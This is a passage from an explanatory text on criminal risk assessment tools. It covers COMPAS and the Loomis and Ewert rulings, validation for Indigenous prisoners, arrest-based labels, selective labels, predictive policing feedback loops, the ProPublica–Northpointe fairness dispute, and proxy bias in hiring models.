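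Some of the norm groups are also small. The composite includes 1,700 women. If 13.6% of them came from jails, as in the composite as a whole, the norm group for women in jail has about 230 members, or 23 per decile, so chance strongly affects where each cut point falls.

Northpointe built a third scale, for pretrial release, on data from felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. It predicts failure to appear in court and new felony arrests. In the same *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the company writes that a pretrial tool should have proven its predictive validity in the jurisdiction that uses it. By that standard, results from Kent County are not enough to justify using the scale elsewhere.

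### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

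Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because its method was secret, it described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. According to the department's draft, the comparison group included New Yorkers and Californians but nobody from Wisconsin.

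The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not inspect the weights, but he could check the answers about his record that went into the score. The court allowed judges to consider group data as one factor among several. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, because Northpointe kept the method secret. Loomis believed that being male raised his score. The state replied that the department gave men and women the same assessment and then ranked each person against a norm group of the same sex. The court did not settle this dispute, but held that using sex makes the tool more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women and ignoring the difference would misclassify both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. The court did not rule on equal protection because Loomis had not brought that claim.

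The court's argument from accuracy suits a tool that predicts a lower risk for a woman than for a man with the same record. But if a tool ranks people within their own sex, and women's raw scores run lower than men's, a woman gets a higher decile than a man with the same raw score because she ranks higher among women than he does among men. This happens even if women with that score reoffend less often. A "high risk" label would then mean a lower chance of reoffending for women than for men, and a judge who read it the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. PATTERN avoids part of this problem by using separate points and cut points for women.

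Under the ruling, judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
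- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk. (The best known is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of Broward County, Florida, which Northpointe disputes.)
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for a Wisconsin population. Agencies must keep monitoring and re-norming such tools as populations change.
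- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections staff, not for sentencing.

If someone validated the tool in Wisconsin, reports could drop that caution or replace it with an explanation of the results. The department's comparison of norm groups could not validate the tool, because it had no data on who reoffended. The caution is also hard to act on, because a judge who reads it learns that a score may be wrong for people in Wisconsin, but not whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

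Evidence from other states was mixed. The court cited a New York study that found satisfactory accuracy. In 2007, reviewers in California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study there reported an AUC of 0.70 for general reoffending and a lower one for violence. The court also wrote that COMPAS seemed to predict better for white people than for Black people. One of the court's sources had outcomes for only 276 men, and Northpointe objected that just one of the white men had reoffended. With a single reoffender, the AUC for white men depends entirely on where his score ranks among theirs. Test data, like training data, can therefore include too few people from a group.

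### How well scores predict in new samples

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 widely used tools, covering 597,665 people in seven countries. Its main analysis kept the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool. The AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use, had the highest pooled AUC, at 0.73. No other tool's was above 0.66. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 main studies to be at high risk of bias.

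Some tools had no independent test. The review found no eligible validation study of Indiana's system or of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses to divert people from prison. The only validation studies of Ohio's system and of OASys, the system used in England and Wales, were by the tools' developers. COMPAS had one large independent study.

The most serious gap is in calibration, which only two of the 36 studies reported, both for Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. They divided the number of reoffenders the tool predicted by the number observed, so a perfect result is 1. One study found a ratio of 1.90, which means the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. The other found 1.30, but its margin of error ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the tool could have been well calibrated there.

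A tool's AUC can stay almost the same in a new population even when its predicted rates are badly wrong. Suppose a tool divides people into two equal groups and correctly predicts that 20% of one and 40% of the other will reoffend. A second state adopts it, but there the true rates are 10% and 20%. The tool now predicts twice as many reoffenders as there are, yet its AUC falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, because the second group is still the riskier one. Researchers who reported only the AUC would conclude that the tool had transferred well. It may still be good enough for an agency that wants to give its places on a treatment programme to the riskiest people, but it would mislead a judge who treats "40%" as a reason to refuse probation.

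### *Ewert v. Canada*: five tools and no validation

In Canada, a prisoner challenged risk tools on the ground that nobody had shown they worked for people like him. Jeffrey Ewert identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. From 2000, he filed grievances with the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons. By the time the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the case concerned five tools:

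| Tool | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Psychopathy, and in practice also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Probability of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender | Risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

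The developers had built and tested all five risk assessment tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. The Correctional Service considered results from some of the tools when it set Ewert's security level, decided whether to recommend parole and refused him escorted absences.

Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, because of cultural differences. He could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound. He gave little weight to a 2013 study that supported the psychopathy checklist, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the trial judge preferred Hart's evidence.

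Canadian law requires the Correctional Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered only record-keeping, and that a risk score can't be "accurate" or "inaccurate", only a strong or weak predictor. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments, noting that experts on both sides had treated accuracy as something they could test.

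An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to prove this, only that the Correctional Service had not taken reasonable steps to check. The Service had known of the concern since 2000, and it had tested other tools for the same problem and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. In 2005 it closed Ewert's grievance, saying that a review was under way, and two courts later dismissed a challenge from him partly because of that review. By the time of the trial, there was no evidence that the review had been finished. The majority declared that the Correctional Service had broken the law. Two of the nine judges dissented and read the duty as a duty to keep correct records.

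Ewert also claimed that the tools violated his rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but he lost on this claim. To show that using them was arbitrary, he had to prove that the scores had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. To show discrimination in the way he alleged, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners and that these prisoners were treated more harshly as a result. The trial evidence, including Hart's, established only that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, which was not enough for either argument.

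Ewert won his claim under the statute because the Correctional Service had not done the research. His Charter claim failed because he had to prove a harm that only such research could have revealed, though the Correctional Service was in a much better position to do it than a prisoner was. The court also pointed out that a tool could instead underestimate the risk for a cultural group, which would endanger the public.

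The declaration required the Correctional Service, if it wanted to keep using the five tools, to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and to stop using them or adjust their use if the results required it. This goes further than the Wisconsin ruling, which required a warning about the missing validation but did not order anyone to do the validation. The declaration did not overturn any decision about Ewert.

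### What tests on Indigenous people have found

Six years later, Canada's prison ombudsman judged that little had changed. He wrote in the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) that the Correctional Service had still not responded publicly to the ruling, and that there was no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous people and no date for one. Indigenous people made up a third of federal prisoners, so there were enough people to study.

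The Correctional Service commissioned a review from outside academics, which covered 91 studies of 22 tools. According to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's summary, most of the tools predicted reoffending among Indigenous people at least acceptably, but most were consistently less accurate for them than for others. Two tools that the Correctional Service developed itself were among the worst.

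The Correctional Service has also studied its Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff choose a new prisoner's security level and was not one of the five tools in the case. In-house researchers, guided by a panel of outside academics, tested the scale separately on several groups, including Indigenous women and Black men. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (Correctional Service of Canada, 2023) concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for that group. By early 2025, the Service was developing guidance to help staff consider prisoners' Indigenous social history and strengths when setting security levels, and was setting up an advisory circle of Indigenous elders, researchers and practitioners (Correctional Service of Canada, *CSC Research Progress Overview*, 2025). The guidance and advisory circle may improve decisions, but they do not test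 the tools that Ewert challenged.

Another government department did test a revised version of one of them, Static-99R. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men with convictions for sexual crimes. Static-99R ranked the Indigenous men less accurately, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.72 for the white men. But its predicted rates of sexual reoffending for Indigenous men matched the observed rates well, and the researchers concluded that its use on them was justified. They reached the opposite conclusion about a related tool, Static-2002R, which overestimated Indigenous men's risk and had an AUC of 0.61, though that figure is based on only 101 men.

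This is the best evidence that a tool built mostly on white people can give Indigenous people accurate probabilities. It is limited because a co-developer of the original Static-99 co-wrote the study, and because all the men came from groups that officials had already classed as having high risk or needs. In another sample, the earlier version of the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as were observed, so good calibration in one population does not guarantee it in another.

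The Government of British Columbia reports that its own tool, the CRNA, predicts reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Its evaluation also found that probation officers interpreted some items differently from one another. Some recorded a problem whenever it was present, and others only if they thought it had contributed to the offending.

The most detailed figures concern the Criminal Risk Index, a score based on 38 items about a man's criminal record that is used to decide how intensive a rehabilitation programme he needs. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) followed 24,972 men after their first release, between 2006 and 2012, and counted those who returned to federal custody for an offence within three years.

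| Score | Indigenous men who returned | Non-Indigenous men who returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 12% | 5% |
| 8 to 13 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 to 17 | 28% | 21% |
| 18 to 21 | 34% | 28% |
| 22 or more | 42% | 35% |
| All | 30% | 19% |

The index's AUC was 0.644 for Indigenous men and 0.692 for other men. The Correctional Service of Canada calls this excellent predictive validity, which is too favorable a description. Both figures come from the data its researchers used to develop the index, and such tests tend to overstate a tool's accuracy. Even so, 0.644 is in the lower half of the range that Fazel and colleagues found in independent studies.

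In every score band in the table, Indigenous men returned to custody more often than non-Indigenous men, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Applying each band's average rate to everyone would therefore underestimate the risk for Indigenous men, the opposite of the error Ewert feared. This assumes that returns to custody measure reoffending equally well in both groups. PATTERN similarly underpredicts reoffending by Native American men.

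Such an error can hurt or help the people scored, depending on how officials use the score. The Correctional Service suggests no programme for men who score 1 to 7 and a moderate one for those who score 8 to 17. Indigenous men in the lowest band return to custody about as often as non-Indigenous men in the next band up (12% compared with 13%), but by default they would get no programme. Separate cut points for Indigenous men would give more of them help. But the Correctional Service also suggests that the index could identify men for early release, and separate cut points would then keep more Indigenous men in prison.

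### Why youth counts for so much

Northpointe illustrates the weight of age with a hypothetical man of 51. He has been arrested for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence, which puts him in the top decile for history of violence. But he was first arrested at 33 and has always complied with supervision, and his predicted risk of violence is in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be in decile 8, which counts as high risk. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision can score medium or high with no arrests for violence.

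Northpointe uses age because it is one of the best predictors of violent reoffending. The formula counts youth twice, through current age and age at first arrest. A 20-year-old's first arrest can't have happened after 20, so he can't get the large deduction that an older man gets for a late first arrest. Counting youth twice may well improve predictions on average, but it leaves a young person few ways to lower the score other than getting older.

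Because age matters so much, a tool can go wrong when it is used on a population with a different age mix, or when young people's behaviour changes over time. Suppose a tool scores people on age alone, and its developers found that 50% of 25-year-olds and 20% of 45-year-olds reoffended. A county where 80% of defendants are 25 and the rest are 45 starts to use it. The tool predicts that 44% will reoffend, and if the two rates are the same there, 44% do. The predicted probabilities are still accurate despite the different age mix, but a young population ranked against an older norm group will fill the top deciles.

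If the rate among 25-year-olds later drops to 30%, the tool will still predict that 44% of the county's defendants will reoffend. Only 28% will, so it overpredicts by more than half. In another county, where only 20% of defendants are 25, it predicts 26% and the actual rate is 22%. The same outdated weight causes a much larger error where more of the defendants are young, and in both counties the tool overestimates the risk only for young defendants.

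The age mix also affects the AUC. In a prison that holds only young adults, age can no longer separate people who reoffend from those who don't, so the AUC falls even if every weight is still right. A lower AUC in a new place is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the tool is biased against the people there.

In 2012 and 2013, Wisconsin was still ranking people against a norm group assessed in 2004 and 2005. The department found median ages within two years of the norm group's, but its comparison included no data on how often young people reoffended.

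## What a balanced sample cannot fix: arrests as labels, missing outcomes and unequal base rates

Even data on who reoffended can mislead, because they are mostly records of arrests, which depend on what police do as well as on what people do. A group can be well represented in such data and still get inaccurate predictions. In 2018, Black people made up 13% of US residents but 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes, according to Beck's *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics brief. Arrest records therefore include many Black people, but they omit offences that led to no arrest and don't show what people in jail would have done if they had been free.

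### An accurate model of arrests

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, leave prison, and 40% of each group commit a new offence within two years. Police arrest only people who have reoffended, but they arrest reoffenders from group B twice as often as those from group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
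| Chance that police arrest a reoffender | 25% | 50% |
| People with a new arrest | 100 | 200 |
| Risk that the model learns | 10% | 20% |

The model's figures are accurate for arrests, but both underestimate reoffending, A's by much more, so the tool makes B look twice as risky as A. A court that treats anyone above 15% as high risk would flag everyone in B and nobody in A. The sample is already balanced, and increasing it to 100,000 people from each group would only make the same two figures more precise.

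A validation study would not catch the error either, because 20% of the people scored at 20% are arrested again. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that a tool can look fair when tested against rearrest but be unfair by the same measure when tested against reoffending.

Hiding people's group from the model doesn't help much if the model still uses their prior arrests. If everyone in the example had committed four earlier offences, people in A would have one prior arrest on average and people in B two, so B would still score higher. Using prior arrests would be a problem even if the label were perfect, because one arrest stands for about four offences in A but two in B. A tool that gives a person from each group the same points for one arrest therefore overstates the risk of the person from B.

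The example is more realistic for some offences than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. PATTERN's label for general reoffending counts a drug arrest the same way as a robbery arrest.

### Whether arrests for violence are a better label

Defenders of arrest data reply that violent crime is different. A victim usually reports the offence to the police, who then have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Victims can also describe their attackers, which gives researchers a measure of offending that does not depend on arrests. Beck compared arrests with answers from a national survey of 151,055 households.

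| Share who were Black, 2018 | All nonfatal violence | Serious nonfatal violence |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders, as victims described them | 28.9% | 35.9% |
| Offenders in incidents reported to police | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| People arrested | 33.0% | 36.1% |

"Serious" here means rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault. The share of arrests does not differ significantly from the share of offenders in any of these comparisons. If police arrested Black offenders twice as often as others for the same violence, Black people's share of arrests would be far higher. The evidence is weaker for Hispanic people, who made up 21% of arrests for serious violence but 12% of the offenders in reported incidents. Some victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic, which may account for part of that difference.

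National shares can match even if the chance of arrest varies widely between offenders. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, each of whom was Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% for white offenders and 44% for Black offenders) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%). For violent crime, arrest labels may therefore understate the risk of Black offenders relative to white ones, the reverse of the usual concern.

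Most of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. If a man in each city has a 20% chance of committing an assault that the police hear about, his chance of being arrested for it is about 5% in Memphis and 11% in Nashville. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the Memphis man's risk. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may cooperate less, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

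Their incidents include only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. Police records also class most Hispanic people as white. Still, the two studies together make it hard to argue that arrests for serious violence greatly exaggerate Black people's share of offending nationally. They don't justify using a label that counts every kind of arrest.

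A developer who switches to violent arrests as the label gets a better label but fewer positive cases to train on. Among the released men in the PATTERN study, 47% were rearrested or returned to custody, but only about 19% were rearrested for violence. Small groups would then have even fewer positive cases, so a larger sample becomes more useful once the label is better.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

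A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend only if the defendant is out of custody. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision the tool is meant to inform also determines whose outcomes are in the data.

In a hypothetical example, a judge decides whether to release 200 defendants whose files look identical. Half have a job to return to, which the judge hears about in court but the files do not record. If the judge released everyone, 20 of the 100 with jobs would reoffend, as would 60 of the 100 without. The judge releases only those with jobs, so the data include outcomes for only those 100. A tool trained on these data would estimate a 20% risk for people with this file, when the true figure for all 200 is 40%. More cases from the same judge would produce the same estimate.

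Missing outcomes can create a racial gap where none exists if judges treat two groups differently. Suppose they release everyone in group A with this file, but only those in group B who also have jobs. The tool learns a risk of 40% for A and 20% for B, so the group that judges treat more harshly looks safer. The error could run the other way if judges release the riskier members of a group by mistake.

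Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges, if the court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 100 of 200 defendants and 20 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases all 200 of a similar group and 80 reoffend. The extra 100 people the lenient judge released must include about 60 reoffenders. This method cannot estimate reoffending among defendants whom every judge would jail. Employers similarly cannot observe how the applicants they reject would have performed.

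### When predictions steer the next data

Police may also use predictions to decide where to patrol, and the patrols then produce the next round of records. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second because police used to patrol the first more. The department has 100 patrols a month, and each records one crime wherever it goes. If a program divides the patrols in proportion to past records, the next month adds 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, so the false difference persists. If the program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, that district's share of the records rises from 60% to 80% after one month and 87% after two. In both cases, the bias remains even though every record is accurate and the dataset keeps growing.

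In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published crime-forecasting algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city and about equally common among Black and white residents. The algorithm would still have targeted Black people for drug policing at about twice the rate of white people. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues proved that in a simplified model, a district with slightly more crime than its neighbour eventually receives all the patrols. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop but do not stop it.

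The remedy is to correct for where police looked. In the example, dividing each district's new records by its share of patrols gives 60/0.6 and 40/0.4, or 100 for both. This correction works only if both districts still get some patrols.

There is much less evidence from the field than from these simulations. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler examined an experiment in Los Angeles in which officers followed an algorithm's map on some days and a crime analyst's map on others. The racial mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. The comparison also can't rule out a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. The algorithm forecast burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report, so a feedback loop had less chance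 to develop than it would with drug offences. The result is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, but the experiment did not test what happens when a department retrains a model on its own drug arrests for years.

A similar loop could affect risk scores. If probation officers watch high-scoring people more closely, they will detect more of their violations, and some tools count a return to custody as reoffending.

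### ProPublica and Northpointe on Broward County

The best-known dispute over risk scores concerns both the label and the base rate. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black people. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

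The error rates come from 7,214 people with enough follow-up. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
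| Flagged people who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black ones.

Northpointe relied on the last row of the table, which gives the tool's predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the finding of racial bias because a flag meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of flagged people in both groups had a new arrest, but said the unequal errors among the rest were still a bias.

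Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied that the disparity grew when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely to get a false high rating. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica also noted that the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, was lower for Black defendants (1.61) than for white ones (2.23), and wrongly inferred that a white person with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black person with one. The ratio measures only how much a flag raises a group's odds of reoffending above its starting odds. Because Black defendants had a higher base rate, 63% of those flagged reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

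### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two sides were asking for things that no tool could deliver together in Broward County. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which all fall on the share 1 − p who do not reoffend. Therefore

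FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29%. Among 1,000 people in the group with the higher base rate, the tool correctly flags 325 and wrongly flags 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend. Among 1,000 people in the other group, it correctly flags 260 and wrongly flags 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend.

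The same calculation shows how much of ProPublica's finding follows from the base rates. If COMPAS's overall predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) had applied to both groups, base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants would still have given false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. That gap is 16 points, and ProPublica observed 21. The actual gap is wider mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

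Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They asked for three things:

- Calibration: this must hold within each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

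These conflict because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If the two shared averages are m₁ for people who have the outcome and m₀ for those who don't, then p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0). The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates, and Kleinberg and colleagues extend it to conditions that hold only approximately.

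A court therefore has to choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that keeping both false positive rates and predictive values equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead use a different cut-off for each group, but a flag would then no longer mean the same risk for both. She considers separate cut-offs preferable in some cases, because a small difference in predictive value allows a wide range of error rates.

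Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a court gave 12 months to everyone it flagged and nothing to everyone else, Black defendants who were never rearrested would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were never rearrested.

### Age, a data error and later reassessments

Part of the gap comes from age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that the median age at assessment in the Broward data was 27 for Black people and 33 for white people. They tested a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, about half the gap that ProPublica found, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

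ProPublica also found, in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending, that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues object that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, when COMPAS scores seem to fall faster with age among the young. ProPublica's published model in fact sorted people into three age bands. But the middle band runs from 25 to 45, and Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone lowers the raw general score by about 0.84 over those years, which would be about four deciles in Northpointe's composite norm group. If Black defendants were younger within that band, some of the effect of age would have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

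Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the COMPAS score and could predict the remainder almost as well without race as with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. This remains a conjecture because they lacked the answers on work, education and drug use that also feed into the scores. It also leaves open whether age and criminal history are fair to use. After adjusting for age, sex, number of priors and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

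ProPublica's data also overstated the rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had not correctly applied the two-year cut-off to reoffenders, so people assessed late in the period stayed in the two-year file if they had a new arrest but dropped out if they did not. Correcting this lowers the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. By Chouldechova's identity, the predictive value must then fall from 61% to about 52%. The racial gap remains after the correction, but nearly half of the flags were wrong, which makes the score less useful than either side had claimed.

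Researchers were still re-examining the data ten years after the article. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias*, tried a range of prediction methods and found that accuracy settled at around 66 to 67%, with more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones. The pattern therefore isn't unique to Northpointe's formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the now common view that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about different measures.

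Some critics think this is too lenient on COMPAS. *Reevaluating COMPAS* tests whether groups' average scores track their rates of reoffending, and finds significant deviations on four measures. A fully calibrated probability would pass such a test automatically, as shown above. But a COMPAS decile is a rank, so it can mean roughly the same risk in both groups even if the difference between their average scores overstates or understates the difference between their reoffending rates.

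### What a different sample would change in Broward County

Black defendants made up half of the 7,214 people in the Broward data. Because 1,795 of them had no new arrests, chance could shift their false positive rate by only about 2 points in either direction. Adding more Black or white defendants would make the two error rates more precise without bringing them closer together. COMPAS was developed on data from other places, a point raised in the dispute over its use in Wisconsin, so its weights may not have suited Broward. But methods that Farič and Bratko ran on the Broward data gave the same pattern of errors.

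The sample did limit what could be learned about smaller groups. ProPublica's regression estimated that the odds of a medium or high score were four times as high for Native American defendants as for comparable white defendants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below equal odds to about 18 times as high. These data therefore could not show whether COMPAS treated Native Americans fairly.

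The results for women suggest a different cause. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward did not use, so the county could have reduced this difference without collecting new data.

That leaves the difference in base rates between Black and white defendants, which makes most of the gap in false positives unavoidable. If both groups reoffended equally often, police would have to be about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one to produce base rates of 51% and 39%. That is plausible for drug offences, but the victim survey gives little support for it in cases of serious violence. Broward's label includes both kinds of offence, and arrest records alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from policing. Researchers would need another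 measure of offending, such as confidential interviews in which people report their own crimes, but Fogliato and colleagues note that such studies have mainly followed young people in a few places, including Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona.

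## Hiring models trained on past applicants and employees

Like courts, employers see only some of the outcomes they want to predict. A firm that trains a screening model on its own records has data only on people who applied and performance ratings only for those it hired. What the model learns depends on which of these records the developer uses as the label.

### What a firm's own records leave out

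Suppose a firm received 10,000 applications, 7,000 from men and 3,000 from equally able women. Its recruiters interviewed 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The interviewers treated both sexes alike and hired 30% of the people they met. Managers later gave two-thirds of those hired a good rating.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's share | What the firm does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% | Whether people who never applied would have suited the job |
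| Interviewed | 1,400 | 300 | 18% | Whether it would have hired any of the other 8,300 applicants |
| Hired | 420 | 90 | 18% | How the other 1,190 interviewees would have performed |
| Rated well | 280 | 60 | 18% | How good people's work was, apart from their managers' opinion of it |

Only the recruiters were biased. If the developer labels every applicant as hired or not hired, the model learns that 6% of men and 3% of women succeed, and it repeats the recruiters' bias. If the developer trains it only on the people who were interviewed, it learns that 30% of each sex succeed. Employee ratings also give equal figures for men and women, although the women's figure comes from only 90 people.

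Training on interviewees works here because the interviewed women were typical of the women who applied. If recruiters had interviewed only outstanding women, the model would overestimate the other female applicants. Courts have the same selective labels problem with defendants they never release. More applications from women would not correct the first label, because the firm would still hire only 3% of them.

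### How a word or a college comes to stand for gender

The developer might delete the gender field and retrain the model on all 10,000 applicants. One in five of the women, 600 in all, has the word "women's" on her résumé, perhaps because she captained a women's team, and none of the men do. The firm hired 18 of these 600 women (3%) and 492 of the other 9,400 applicants (5.2%). Because the word predicts rejection, the model lowers the score of any résumé that contains it. The word has become a proxy for gender, meaning a feature that carries information about a trait left out of the model's training data.

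Deleting the gender field helps women whose résumés do not otherwise reveal their gender, because the model then groups them with the men. The model still penalizes women whose résumés do reveal it. If the developer also deletes gendered words, the name of a women's college can have the same effect. If that is removed too, the model may use a combination of hobbies, job titles and phrases that are each only slightly more common among women.

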